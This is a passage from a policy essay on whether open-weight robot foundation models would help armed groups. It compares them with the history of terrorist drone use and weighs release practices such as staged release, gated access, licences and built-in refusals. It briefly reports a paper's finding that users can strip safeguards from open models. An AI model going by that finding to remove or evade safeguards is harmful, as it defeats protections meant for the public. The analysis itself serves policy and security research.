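In a real chore, failures at different steps are linked, which can make the robot's success rate lower or higher than 59 percent. A mug held at an odd angle is harder to put in the rack, which lowers the rate. But if dim lighting causes nearly all the failures, they will happen on the same evenings, and the robot will finish the chore on more of the other evenings, which raises the rate.

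Recovering from failures makes a bigger difference. If the robot can notice that a step has failed and retry it once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole chore 95 percent. This only works when a failure does no damage. A robot can try again to grip a mug that has slipped back onto the counter, but not one that has smashed on the floor. A drone has less chance to retry than an arm on a table, because its battery is constantly running down.

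### What a user still has to supply

A user first needs a robot. The easiest choice is one that the model has already been trained to control. MolmoAct2, a model from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has been trained to control LeRobot's low-cost arms, for example. Someone who has such an arm and wants it to do a simple job, like picking up a coloured cube, needs little more than the patience to follow instructions.

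To adapt a model to a new job or a new machine, the user needs demonstrations. A hobbyist or researcher who adapted NVIDIA's model to a humanoid with a new pair of hands, in a release titled *GR00T N1.7*, used around 200 demonstrations for each household object, including a doll, a bottle and a tube of toothpaste. At one minute per demonstration, each object would take more than three hours of careful work. The adapted model may also handle only a narrow range of tasks. Another release titled *GR00T N1.7*, for a two-armed robot, covers three kinds of task and comes with a warning to expect little transfer beyond them.

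Computing power has become a minor obstacle. Hugging Face says MolmoAct2 needs about 12 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, and that a light form of fine-tuning fits on a single 24-gigabyte card, which an expensive gaming computer would have. A user without one can rent a machine online. World action models need more, and one in the LeRobot library takes 24 to 32 gigabytes just to run. Running a model aboard a moving robot is harder because the computer must be small, light and low-power. OpenFlyV2's designers had to compress the model's memory of its flight and cut the calculation for each chunk to a single step.

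Integration, which means getting the model, cameras, motors and software to work together, probably takes the most skill. The numbers from the action head must go to the right joints, in the right order and units. The camera's view must roughly match the one in the recorded demonstrations. If the model takes half a second to respond, the software must allow for how far the robot has moved in that time. None of this is secret or especially advanced, and a robotics student could do it. But mistakes rarely produce an error message. The arm just misses, and the user has to work out whether the camera, the wiring, the demonstrations or the model is at fault.

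Finally, the user has to test the result, which takes longer than people expect. A robot that puts a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials could have a true success rate as low as 75 percent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is above 95 percent, the user would need to see about 59 successes in a row. Changing the table, the lamp or the bowl would mean starting again. Someone working at home with one robot arm also has to put the block back by hand after each trial. XDOF can complete 480 trials in a day, but it has six robot stations working in parallel and people to label every collision and missed grasp.

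## What would an open robot model add for an armed group?

A robot needs less testing if its user can tolerate more failures. A car factory can tolerate very few, but an armed group might accept many more. Fishman's case for concern starts from this difference.

He argues that a weapon that picks its own targets has three practical drawbacks. It may hit the wrong thing, it wastes money when it fails, and its mistakes create political and moral problems for whoever used it. These drawbacks restrain governments more than terrorist groups, which are often willing to attack civilians and to use cheap, inaccurate weapons. For such a group, an open model of modest ability running on a small computer may be enough.

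Fishman also argues that AI's effect on the least skilled people matters as much as its effect on experts. AI coding tools have made strong programmers better and let people who can't program build working software. If something similar happens with machines, more people will be able to commit violence from a distance. This is one reason he expects attacks with AI-guided weapons within the next few years. The forecast is vague because he published it in March 2026 but wrote most of the article in late 2024, and because he doesn't say how much of the guiding the AI would have to do.

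A group that doesn't need precision can tolerate only some of a robot's failures. Suppose someone builds a robot to drill holes in park benches and doesn't care which benches it drills. The robot can still do the job if it mistakes one bench for another, but not if it tips over at the kerb. Today's open models have many failures that, like tipping over, stop the robot from doing the task at all. Fishman also notes that many groups calibrate their violence carefully, and those groups would want a machine that does what they intended.

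Righetti and Boulanin are more concerned with engineering effort. They rate the risk of open robotics work partly by how mature it is and how much expertise someone would need to misuse it. A theoretical paper ranks lower than a finished software package because the reader would have to build everything. An open surgical robot could be used to hurt people, but drone flight software worries them more because it is easier to misuse directly and a machine that travels can do more widespread harm. When they call general robot models increasingly "misuse-ready", they mean that the models are maturing and take less expertise to misuse.

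That reasoning is sound, but it leaves out how much work remains for the user, which at present is still a lot. Righetti and Boulanin also write that any motivated individual or group can already make mobile weapons from open designs and shop-bought components. If that is true, a robot model can't lower the barrier much further. The failed plots that Dass collected suggest that it isn't true of most individuals. But those people could already get drones and free software, so something else stopped them, and a better model might not have helped.

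Sinha and colleagues write about robots in the home and do not discuss armed groups or open weights. They consider misuse ranging from an owner testing whether the robot will do something mildly unsafe to an attacker deliberately turning it into a weapon. They expect the room for abuse to grow with every skill the robot learns. This matters most for someone who has bought a finished robot and has to find instructions that make it misbehave. A group with open weights can retrain the model instead. Free-form instructions would appeal to that group because typing a sentence takes less skill than programming a machine.

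### Reasons for doubt

Politicians and analysts have often wrongly predicted that terrorists would master an advanced technology. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never shown a serious capability. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States, but as of May 2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers used knives and vehicles. Terrorists do adopt new ways of communicating early, from newspapers to social media, because they want an audience, but they tend to use weapons that are cheap and easy to get.

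CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". AI can organise information and explain it to a beginner, but it does not replace the trust, coordination, money and experience that an advanced operation also needs. CSIS thinks AI will probably make less capable attackers modestly more competent.

That is close to what Fishman predicts. The disagreement is over how much a modest increase matters, which depends on why attacks fail. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article from September 2026, blames many failures on technical incompetence and poor logistics, and argues that better access to information can overcome both. CSIS also cites stress and inexperience, which a chatbot can't do much about. Neither gives figures for how often each cause is decisive. Even good figures would not settle the question for robots, because a robot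 model produces movements rather than information.

Broekaert and Clarke give the most detailed sceptical account in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), a study of how the Islamic State adopts new technology. They argue that adoption usually goes through four phases. Early experiments go badly, repeated attempts and better commercial products then improve the results, use rises sharply after a breakthrough, and finally governments respond and the two sides adapt to each other. Within the Islamic State, fighters and supporters tend to start the experiments, and the organisation later endorses what works.

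The group seems to be near the beginning of this process with AI. In June 2025 a magazine published by its Afghan branch declared the use of AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, but the publisher soon retracted this as a mistake. The magazine's advice showed a shallow understanding of the technology. For example, it suggested asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke also read supporters' online discussions and found proposals to use AI in operations, but little sign that anyone had done so successfully.

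They still describe open models that people run on their own computers as one of the most worrying and least analysed parts of the problem, because no company can see what the user asks. They expect some of the AI navigation software from the war in Ukraine to reach Islamic State affiliates, although the affiliates may decide that simple drones are a better use of their money.

Sceptics have also been wrong about drones. Broekaert and Clarke quote the terrorism analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he and many others dismissed early warnings. They had pictured terrorists flying large military drones, which American aircraft would shoot down, and did not foresee what the Islamic State would do with small ones. Analysts could make the same mistake with robots if they dismiss the threat because an armed humanoid seems far-fetched.

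### Boko Haram's chatbots

The best new evidence against the sceptics comes from Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) writes that former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram described AI use dating back years. The underlying study is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said that both main factions used AI to help with weapons, tactical planning, security and reviewing missions. Earlier analysts had thought jihadists were adopting AI much more slowly and less systematically.

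These interviews are better evidence than online chatter because the people had been inside the organisation. But interviews with 27 former members can't establish how common a practice was or how much difference it made. ISWAP, one of the two factions, reportedly suffered heavy losses in its drone-supported assaults of October 2025. One defeat proves little, but it suggests that a group can use AI widely and still fight badly.

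The study weakens the claim that adoption is slow, but it weakens the claim that change is cumulative much less. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that researchers involved in the study see AI mainly as a way to make existing tactics more efficient, and less as a source of new weapons.

The study is also about chatbots, like much of the evidence in this debate:

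| Source | Technology it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Fishman | Open AI models, including vision software on drones |
| Righetti and Boulanin | Open robotics, including robot foundation models |
| Sinha and colleagues | General-purpose robots in the home |
| CSIS | Chatbots and AI-generated media |
| Broekaert and Clarke | Chatbots and AI-generated media, with some discussion of drones and vehicles |
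| Juelich | Chatbots |

The two sides therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. The sceptics have evidence, but most of it concerns software that produces text and pictures. The people who worry about machines have plausible arguments but no real cases to support them. Fishman's main example of what a drone could run is a vision model, which only has to recognise things in an image. If his forecast comes true through software like that, we will learn little from it about whether open robot foundation models are dangerous.

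Chatbots could still help armed groups use robots, because much of the work of fitting a robot model to a machine is troubleshooting. If Boko Haram's members did get useful technical help from a chatbot, a group with a robot could ask for the same kind of help. In that case, better chatbots might do more than better robot models to make robots easier for armed groups to use.

### Which shortages would a robot model relieve?

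*Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) divides the influences on drone adoption into factors inside a group and enablers outside it. A downloadable model is an outside enabler, like a cheap drone, and the history of drones suggests that the things harder to obtain were mostly internal. For the Islamic State, these were safe territory, organisation and skilled people.

A free model would have saved the Islamic State almost no money, because its drones came with software. Using a model might cost more, since each machine needs a computer that can run the model, and someone has to record demonstrations and test the result. A group could use fewer pilots, but the cartels that reportedly pay or coerce veterans to fly for them would then need robotics engineers, who are harder to recruit.

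A model also doesn't supply motors, batteries or cameras. Dass notes that lone attackers and small cells can already buy commercial drones easily, so they rarely lack parts. Groups in the Sahel are short of drones, which software can't fix. A model that works on many machines could help a group that has lost its usual supplier, because switching to another make of robot would take less engineering. But the Islamic State changed suppliers without this help, since one consumer drone flies much like another.

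A robot model could help an armed group most by easing its shortage of operators. The Islamic State probably relied on a team of pilots over Mosul, as the Azawad Liberation Front did at Gao. *Moving Targets*, a July 2025 article on the war in Ukraine and drone terrorism, argues that more autonomous drones would let a group fly many at once without skilled pilots.

Simpler software already does much of a pilot's work, such as keeping the aircraft steady and following a planned route. A general model adds the ability to act on a new instruction in an unfamiliar place. That is useful to a group that wants one machine to do many jobs, but a group that repeats the same job may get by with narrower software, which is smaller and easier to test.

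Groups that fly many drones would gain the most from needing fewer pilots, but they have usually found ways to train people. In the Sahel, the share of attacks flown by basic operators was already falling before any of these models could fly a drone reliably. A lone attacker needs only one pilot. A good model could save that person weeks of practice on a fast racing drone, but using an ordinary camera drone instead already avoids most of that practice.

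An open robot model could make an armed group easier to organise by reducing the number of pilots it needs. The group would have fewer people to recruit and trust, and fewer who might talk to the police. For a small cell, this could be more useful than the model's ability to fly a drone. The model would not help a group buy equipment in bulk, store it or send it where it is needed, as the Islamic State's committee did.

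Simulation can replace a little of the practice that a group would otherwise need safe territory for, since developers now do much of their training and testing that way. But drone pilots have also had simulators for years, and anyone who relies on a model still has to test it outdoors. Adapting a model to a new machine will probably take more trials than learning to use a ready-made drone, so a robot model could increase a group's need for safe territory.

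### Drones, vehicles, legs and arms

The comparison so far has mostly covered flying machines. Robot models can also control machines that roll, walk or stay on a workbench, and what a model would add for an armed group differs for each type.

Armed groups already know how to use drones, which also have the most capable simple software. Broekaert and Clarke note that people with moderate technical skill can use open autopilots, and that many open vision projects can detect and track objects from the air. A general model therefore adds less to a drone than to a machine without this software. OpenFlyV2 shows that such a model can run aboard a drone, but the model is not yet reliable. If later models do much better, the difference between general and narrow software will start to matter.

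**Wheeled machines** include self-driving cars, which show why forecasts of misuse need caution. Analysts have discussed terrorists' use of them since at least 2015. In 2018 a Finnish security firm said it had "concrete evidence" that the Islamic State was considering them, according to Broekaert and Clarke, but no such attack has happened. One likely reason is that driving is a common skill, so a group seldom lacks drivers. Another is that most software that drives well in traffic belongs to companies, which keep it in expensive vehicles that they monitor. Small ground robots are easier to get, and people can steer them by remote control. A general model could reduce the need for constant steering, as AI has reportedly done for Ukraine's army, but a small wheeled robot still couldn't cross a wall or a ditch.

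Legged robots have improved quickly. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), a white paper from a new American non-profit, describes four-legged and humanoid robots as remarkably robust when walking on rough ground. But engineers had built narrow controllers for jobs like climbing stairs before general models arrived. A general model adds a way to tell the robot where to go and what to do there. An armed group would mainly want a walking robot to go somewhere in place of a person, which a consumer drone already does, usually for less money.

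**Robot arms** benefit the most from general models, because most open models are designed for them and simple software copes badly with untidy objects. But they offer an armed group the least, because it already has people to do manual work, which was not among the scarce inputs in the drone history. The Physical AI Safety Institute concedes that skilled handling is still so difficult for machines that it would be easier for an AI system to get people to do physical tasks than to control a robot. This concession is more credible because the institute exists to persuade people that physical AI is dangerous.

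So far, general models add the most to robot arms, the machines least useful to armed groups. Developers trained their models on arms first because people can cheaply steer one on a table and record the result. The same methods are now spreading to machines that move around, so this limitation may be temporary.

### Where the comparison with drones breaks down

A consumer drone was a finished product, so its buyer got years of engineering for a few hundred dollars. *Moving Targets* recounts that the first Phantom's autopilot handled most of the flying and could hold the aircraft in place even in wind. A downloaded robot model provides only the control software, so an armed group would still need a robot to run it on.

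The robotic equivalent of the Phantom would be a robot that comes with a capable model installed. At least two companies have promised to deliver humanoids to homes in 2026, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute. Their owners won't have to fit a model to a machine, which is the hardest step. The worry that Sinha and colleagues raise about instructions would then matter more, and open weights might matter less, because buyers wouldn't need to download a model. Manufacturers have good reasons to run the model on the robot, since a robot that depends on a distant server is slower and stops working when the connection drops. The institute expects running models on the robot to make misuse harder to prevent, even when the model is not open.

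A model is a file, so once one group has fine-tuned a model that works, another group with the same machine could start from a copy, even if the person who made it has died. In the drone history, each group had to train or recruit its own pilots, and it lost their skill when they died. Similarly, Broekaert and Clarke report that the quality of work in the Islamic State's vehicle-bomb workshops fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul, mainly because so many skilled engineers were dying. The four to twelve years that groups took to adopt armed drones may therefore be a poor guide to how fast others would follow a first success with a robot model. They would still need the machine, and somebody who could work out what was wrong when it failed in a new place.

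Downloading a new model can also sometimes improve a robot greatly, so a group's old machines could become more capable without anyone making a suspicious purchase. A drone keeps roughly the range and camera it was sold with, so an owner who wants better ones has to buy another aircraft, which gives a seller or a government another chance to notice.

Finally, an inspector could judge a consumer drone by examining the product, but a robot model has no physical abilities until someone connects it to sensors and motors. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls the abilities it acquires this way "embodiment gain" and notes that the risks may change along with them. How much they change depends on the robot's body. The same model might clear a table with one arm and miss every cup with another. A developer can test a model on a few machines before publishing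 the weights, but can't know which machines other people will connect it to.

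## Would different release practices have made a difference?

Developers can't foresee every machine that people will connect to a model, but they decide what to publish, when and to whom. Those decisions would have made almost no difference to the Islamic State, which mostly flew finished DJI quadcopters bought with closed software already installed. Even Righetti and Boulanin, who worry about openness, call affordable commercial drones the "main enabling factor" behind the improvised drones of the war in Ukraine.

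Open software mattered more to people who built their own aircraft, such as Myanmar's resistance and many FPV pilots, than to people who bought them ready-made. A fair test of a release practice must therefore cover shop-bought quadcopters, home-built drones and the robot models that anyone can now download.

### Withholding details

Researchers can publish their main result but leave out the details readers would need to reproduce it. Righetti and Boulanin give an example from chemistry, where a team warned that AI for drug discovery could also be misused but kept the problematic details out of its paper. Withholding details works best when few people have the knowledge and others would need years to rediscover it.

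Different release practices would probably have done little to hinder the Islamic State's drone programme. The group devised its own simple changes to consumer drones, so developers had no details of them to withhold. ArduPilot's founders could have kept their code private in 2009, which would have affected people who built their own aircraft. But other volunteers were writing similar programs, and one person rewrote ArduPilot from scratch in a winter, so a substitute would probably have appeared within a year or two. Until then, hobbyists and universities would have gone without a free autopilot.

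A robot model takes more work to rebuild. OpenFlyV2, a model that flies a drone to landmarks named in a typed instruction, is a test case because its designers have described it but not yet published the code. Copying it from the description would take tens of thousands of simulated flights and a large team to check the written instructions. No small cell could do that, and a group with land and money would probably train pilots instead or wait for another laboratory to release something similar. Without the code, however, outsiders can't investigate the model's many failures.

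### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps and watches for misuse between steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, releasing four sizes over about nine months, smallest first. Two researchers at Brown University published their own version of the largest size before OpenAI released the original.

The most effective release control would have been for every manufacturer to sell camera drones only to vetted professionals until 2015, two years after the first Phantom. The Islamic State used these drones and would have had few substitutes. If its whole programme had slipped by two years, the bombing would have started in late 2018, after the group had lost Mosul and most of its other land.

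A trial period would have depended on all the manufacturers agreeing to give up sales because of a danger nobody had yet seen. If DJI had acted alone, buyers would have gone to its competitors. It would also have revealed very little, because the first deaths came almost four years after the Phantom went on sale and most armed groups took much longer to start. Film-makers, farmers and rescue teams would have waited two years for no visible reason.

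Staging the release of an AI model gains time only until someone else publishes an equivalent. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives a recent example from cybersecurity in a joint report with another US congressional committee. In April 2026, an American developer judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By September, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level, so holding back the American model had gained about five months.

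A five-month head start is useful in cybersecurity because defenders can use it to repair the flaws that the new model would find. Defenders have much less to repair before a robot model comes out. Police forces and armies would need new equipment and training, which usually take longer than five months. The head start might also be shorter in robotics, where three Chinese models with open weights appeared at about the same time in June 2026. If only one developer staged its release, it would inconvenience students and small companies without delaying an armed group much.

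### Gated access

A developer that gates access gives a model only to people who identify themselves and state a purpose. Righetti and Boulanin point to companies that make DNA to order, which commonly ask customers to do both.

The Islamic State's buyers would have passed a simple version of this check. Siful Haque Sujan's network already ordered under invented names and could have entered a false purpose on a form. A suspicious seller might have stopped some orders, but the network could then have tried another company. The check would have been even weaker for a free autopilot, because one sympathiser with a university email address could have downloaded the code and passed it on.

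The comparison with DNA also makes vetting users look more effective than it would be for downloadable models. A DNA company makes each order itself, so a customer it wrongly approved still has to come back for the next one, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it without asking again. One careless or dishonest user is also enough to leak the model, as happened with Meta's LLaMA 1. Google restricts Gemini Robotics 2.5 more tightly, giving it only to its robotics partners. A leak is less likely and easier to trace when only a few known companies have access.

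Strict access controls make a model harder for legitimate users to get. Many of the people who share recordings through LeRobot probably have no laboratory or company to vouch for them. A group that was refused access could download one of the many open models already in circulation, perhaps in an afternoon, so restricting a new model only matters if it can do something the others can't.

### Reduced capability

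Developers can also release a version that is deliberately bad at something dangerous. The developers of Evo, an AI model that works with DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Less than a month after the release, someone had fine-tuned it on protein shells from a class of viruses that does infect humans. Researchers use these viruses in gene therapy, so the example is evidence that users can easily restore a missing ability, not evidence of an attack. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's conclusion that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final".

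Restoring a missing ability may take longer in robotics because recordings of physical movement are expensive. The collection of sequences that the Evo users needed already existed. The researchers who taught a drone to follow brief instructions used more than 30,000 real flights by certified pilots. If a developer left flying out of a general robot model, a group that wanted to add it would have a lot of work to do, at least until somebody published a good collection of flight recordings.

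Withholding a component makes less difference when many other products can replace it. Physical Intelligence left the step-planning component out of its downloadable π0.5, but a general-purpose language model can now do some of the same work. The omission mostly burdens honest users, who have to find and pay for a replacement too.

Consumer drones could carry very little from the start, so the Islamic State used small munitions. If manufacturers had reduced the payload further, the group could have switched to hobby aircraft, which it already bought, and photographers could not have lifted a decent camera.

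### Built-in refusals

Many developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Robot models are harder to train this way because most of their instructions are harmless on their own. "Go to the blue door" could come from a courier or a burglar, and the model can't tell which from the camera image. A model that refused whenever it was unsure would be of little use for ordinary kitchen tasks such as handing someone a knife.

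Users can probably remove the safeguards from any open model, according to a counter-terrorism benchmark paper published in July 2026. A group could also choose a model that never had safeguards. Refusals would therefore delay a skilled group only slightly. They would be most effective against an unskilled person who has a shop-bought robot and can't alter its model.

Consumer drone software could not have refused commands based on the user's purpose, because the commands did not include it. The pilot of a Phantom moved two sticks, and an autopilot received a list of coordinates.

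### Licences that forbid uses

Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, prohibits customers from arming its general-purpose robots. Righetti and Boulanin think researchers could attach similar terms to open designs and software. A developer could then refuse updates to people who break the terms, bar them from its services or sue them.

A licence would not have changed what the Islamic State flew or delayed it by a day, because contract terms do not deter an organisation that is already bombing people. Even for companies, such terms "can be hard to enforce", as NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) acknowledges.

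Licences have more effect on law-abiding intermediaries than on armed groups themselves. A firm that adapts robots for customers, or a website that hosts altered models, has money and a reputation to lose. If the licence prohibits arming a robot, the firm has a reason to turn down a suspicious job, and a customer it turns down has to find someone else. Runway's Praxis-1 and several other open robot models use Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict what people use the software for.

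Developers could add new terms at little expense, but the terms would be hard to word. A ban on all military use would also apply to a Ukrainian drone workshop or a team that clears mines for an army. Many developers would want to help those people, but others would not.

### Review before publication

In biology, the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, where scientists post papers before journal review, screen submissions for material that could endanger health or security. Robotics has no equivalent. Companies sometimes review their own releases. In 2025, OpenAI postponed an open language model because of safety concerns, then published it that August.

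A review helps only if the reviewers recognise the danger. They would have seen a circuit board for steering model aeroplanes in 2009 and a toy with a camera in 2013. Even terrorism experts dismissed early warnings about small drones, so a panel of engineers would probably have approved both. If the panel had refused, the developer could still have published on an ordinary website, and shops don't need a reviewer's permission to sell a product.

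Reviewers of robot models could draw on the history of drones and ask whether a model controls a machine that travels, whether it runs without a connection and how much work it leaves to the user. It is not too late to review OpenFlyV2. But a reviewer's refusal has little effect if another developer publishes the same thing. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It proposes common standards under which developers may open a model to the extent that they have shown it to be safe. Until such standards exist, strict review mostly delays those who submit to it.

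### When only a few developers have a capability

All these practices work better when the capability is scarce. Suppose only three companies had a model that could guide almost any small machine through an unfamiliar town without further training. An armed group could not build that model or buy a substitute in a shop. Its alternative would be to recruit and train people, which has taken groups months or years. If the companies kept their weights private, they would deny the group a capability it lacked without taking away anything hobbyists already had.

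The situation in December 2026 partly resembles this example. The two models that Playground ranks highest for controlling robots, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are closed, so the leading systems can be out of reach of people who use only what they can download. Both models are slow and still fail often, so they do not yet match the model in the example.

Two things could undermine the advantage. First, competitors may catch up quickly, as Zhipu did in cybersecurity. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Robot data is expensive, which could lengthen the gap, but NVIDIA has already given away a model trained on a very large amount of it. Second, the scarce capability may not be one that armed groups need. Withholding a model that is unmatched only at folding laundry, for example,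 would not prevent violence.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

If a developer deletes a model from Hugging Face, people who have already downloaded it can still use and share their complete copies. In 2023 the French company Mistral released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central website to shut down. Someone can also alter a model, rename it and build it into another product. The House committees warn that tracing these modified versions is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

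The Islamic State lost drones every day, so a successful block on sales would have reduced its fleet within weeks. A group that breaks its robot still has the model and can load the same file onto another robot. But the file becomes less useful if the group can no longer get a suitable robot.

Developers who are unsure whether to release a model have a reason to wait, because they can publish it later but can't take it back once it is out. But waiting only helps if the dangerous part stays unavailable in the meantime, which depends on what other developers do.

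### Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap

Righetti and Boulanin want robotics to develop its own rules instead of copying those of biology or nuclear research. Their roadmap has four parts:

- **Education.** Universities would teach misuse and cybersecurity within ordinary robotics courses, for example while students design a robot for a particular job.
- **Risk assessment.** Funders could require it, journals could review it and professional societies could give prizes for good examples.
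- **Moderation of high-risk material.** The field would sort work into risk levels, then screen papers and gate code at the higher ones. Most work would stay open.
- **Red lines.** Researchers and companies would agree on uses they will not support, and write them into licences or terms of use.

A single university or society can introduce education and prizes immediately, but these would do the least to stop a determined group directly. Screening and gating could do more, but only if people agree on the risk levels. Righetti and Boulanin also warn that laboratories, companies or governments could use the process as an excuse to close their research. For instance, a company might call a rival's free software dangerous.

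Sorting work into risk levels is difficult. One grid, offered as an illustration, rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. A very unlikely disaster scores 1 × 3 = 3. The grid labels this a medium risk, but the key beneath it puts 3 in the low category, which may need no action. This is only a slip in an example, but an attack with an open robot model could well score 3 today, and whether anyone had to act would depend on which label a committee followed.

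Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still disagree about what to prohibit. Voluntary red lines could apply in every country at once, but they may not give anyone a firm legal basis to punish people who cross them.

Righetti and Boulanin make a less prominent proposal that might have helped most with drones. They suggest that a professional committee keep a record of real cases of misuse, including which technology people used and where. The Islamic State published its own aerial footage in August 2014, more than two years before its drones first killed anyone. Someone collecting such cases could have alerted manufacturers while the group was still using drones mostly to film. A record would not keep drones from anyone, but it would hardly inconvenience honest users and would help developers judge when a stricter practice might be worth the burden.

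### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, the robotics organisations Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese manufacturer Unitree signed an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". Crowe reported in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (2022) that people had been posting popular videos of armed commercial robots, some of them made by the signatories.

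Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* reproduces the full text of the pledge. The signatories promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support anyone else who does. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that could reduce the risk. They asked governments to prohibit misuse and asked other companies to make similar pledges.

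The wording leaves the signatories a lot of room, since each company decides for itself when a review is possible and can explore a feature without building it. The signatories also said they did not object to existing technologies that states use for defence and law enforcement. This exception makes little difference for armed groups. Resale matters more, because a manufacturer that carefully reviews its own customers may never deal with the person who buys the robot second-hand.

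The limits of the pledge soon became visible. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle during a military exercise in Cambodia. It looked like a Unitree product, but Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military. If the robot was Unitree's and the company's statement is true, the military got it through somebody else. The request to governments has also achieved little. Righetti and Boulanin, writing in January 2026, found no regulation specific to robotics that dealt with this problem, and described the pledge and similar efforts as "very narrow in scope".

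There is no public evidence that the pledge has kept an armed group from getting a robot, though such evidence would be hard to find because sellers rarely announce that they have turned a customer away. None of the signatories made the Islamic State's drones. A group that can't buy from the signatories can try another manufacturer or use a consumer drone, which is cheaper. The pledge burdens ordinary users very little, so even a small benefit could justify it.

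### American policy on open weights

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and restrict access to models only if the risks became serious enough. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

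NTIA expected restrictions to have some benefits, such as making it harder for malicious people to adapt models that can handle biological data. But it also thought they could slow safety research and drive talent abroad, and would leave the risk in place if other countries kept publishing. NTIA admits that its own plan, which relies on monitoring, has a weakness because evidence of a danger may appear only once a model that poses it exists, possibly with its weights already public. Monitoring would then help only with later models.

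By 2026 the American debate had moved to Chinese models. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, officials were reportedly considering a ban on such models again because of cybersecurity concerns (Uko, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, 2026). A ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. Officials were also considering softer measures, such as limits on government purchasing and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios story.

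Within days, American companies responded with a letter defending open weights, signed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), but OpenAI signed soon afterwards (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). The signatories warned that premature restrictions would weaken competition and send more users to Chinese systems. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, and Meta has published some of the best known.

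Congress has so far preferred promoting American open models to banning Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, despite claims that they had copied American systems. In November the House committees recommended an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contracts and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

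These proposals would do almost nothing about armed groups. They mainly restrict what American companies and agencies may use, so a militant in Mali could still download the same files. That is reasonable, because the committees are worried about economic dependence, espionage and cyberattacks. The US has gone further with robots than with models. It has banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, as AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports.

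The Chinese companies Alibaba, X Square, AGIBOT and Xiaomi have all released robot models with open weights, so an American rule restricting publication would still leave non-state groups with several good substitutes. Any restriction meant to keep robot models scarce would need Chinese developers to take part.

### The case for openness

The harm that withholding a model's weights does to people outside the company is easy to underestimate, because most of them have no part in the decision. Researchers outside the big companies need the weights to study how a model works and why it fails. NTIA gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, which let outside researchers work on methods of training models from human feedback. In robotics, a laboratory that can't run another team's model on its own robot arm has to rely on the developer's video.

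Open weights also let independent experts look for faults and check a developer's safety claims, which matters for machines that can injure people. An auditor with only a web interface can test much less. But openness doesn't guarantee that anyone looks. Righetti and Boulanin cite the XZ Utils case, in which unknown people tried to hide a back door in free software distributed with Linux, and a survey in which most users of the Robot Operating System admitted to investing too little in cybersecurity.

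Competition is another reason to release model weights openly. If only a few companies control the best robot models, they can raise prices or cut off a customer that has built its business on them. A small manufacturer with open weights can keep its robots running after the developer stops supporting the model. A hospital can also run an open model without sending video of its patients to another company, and a student in a country that a developer doesn't serve can use one to learn the field.

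A narrow restriction would preserve most of the benefits of open models. NTIA thought that limits on certain classes of model could sacrifice fewer benefits than broad limits, but regulators would have to define those classes. NTIA's study concentrated on models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes π0.5 and most other open robot models. It conceded that people were already making abusive sexual images with models well below that size. Size is a poor measure of risk for robot models too, because a model with 1 billion parameters that can fly a drone without a connection is more useful to an armed group than one with 27 billion that moves objects around a table.

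## Would controls on hardware have made a difference?

Companies and governments have tried to control how people make, sell and fly consumer drones, usually for reasons other than stopping armed groups, such as keeping hobbyists away from airports. A control that did not hinder the Islamic State may therefore still have been useful.

### Geofencing

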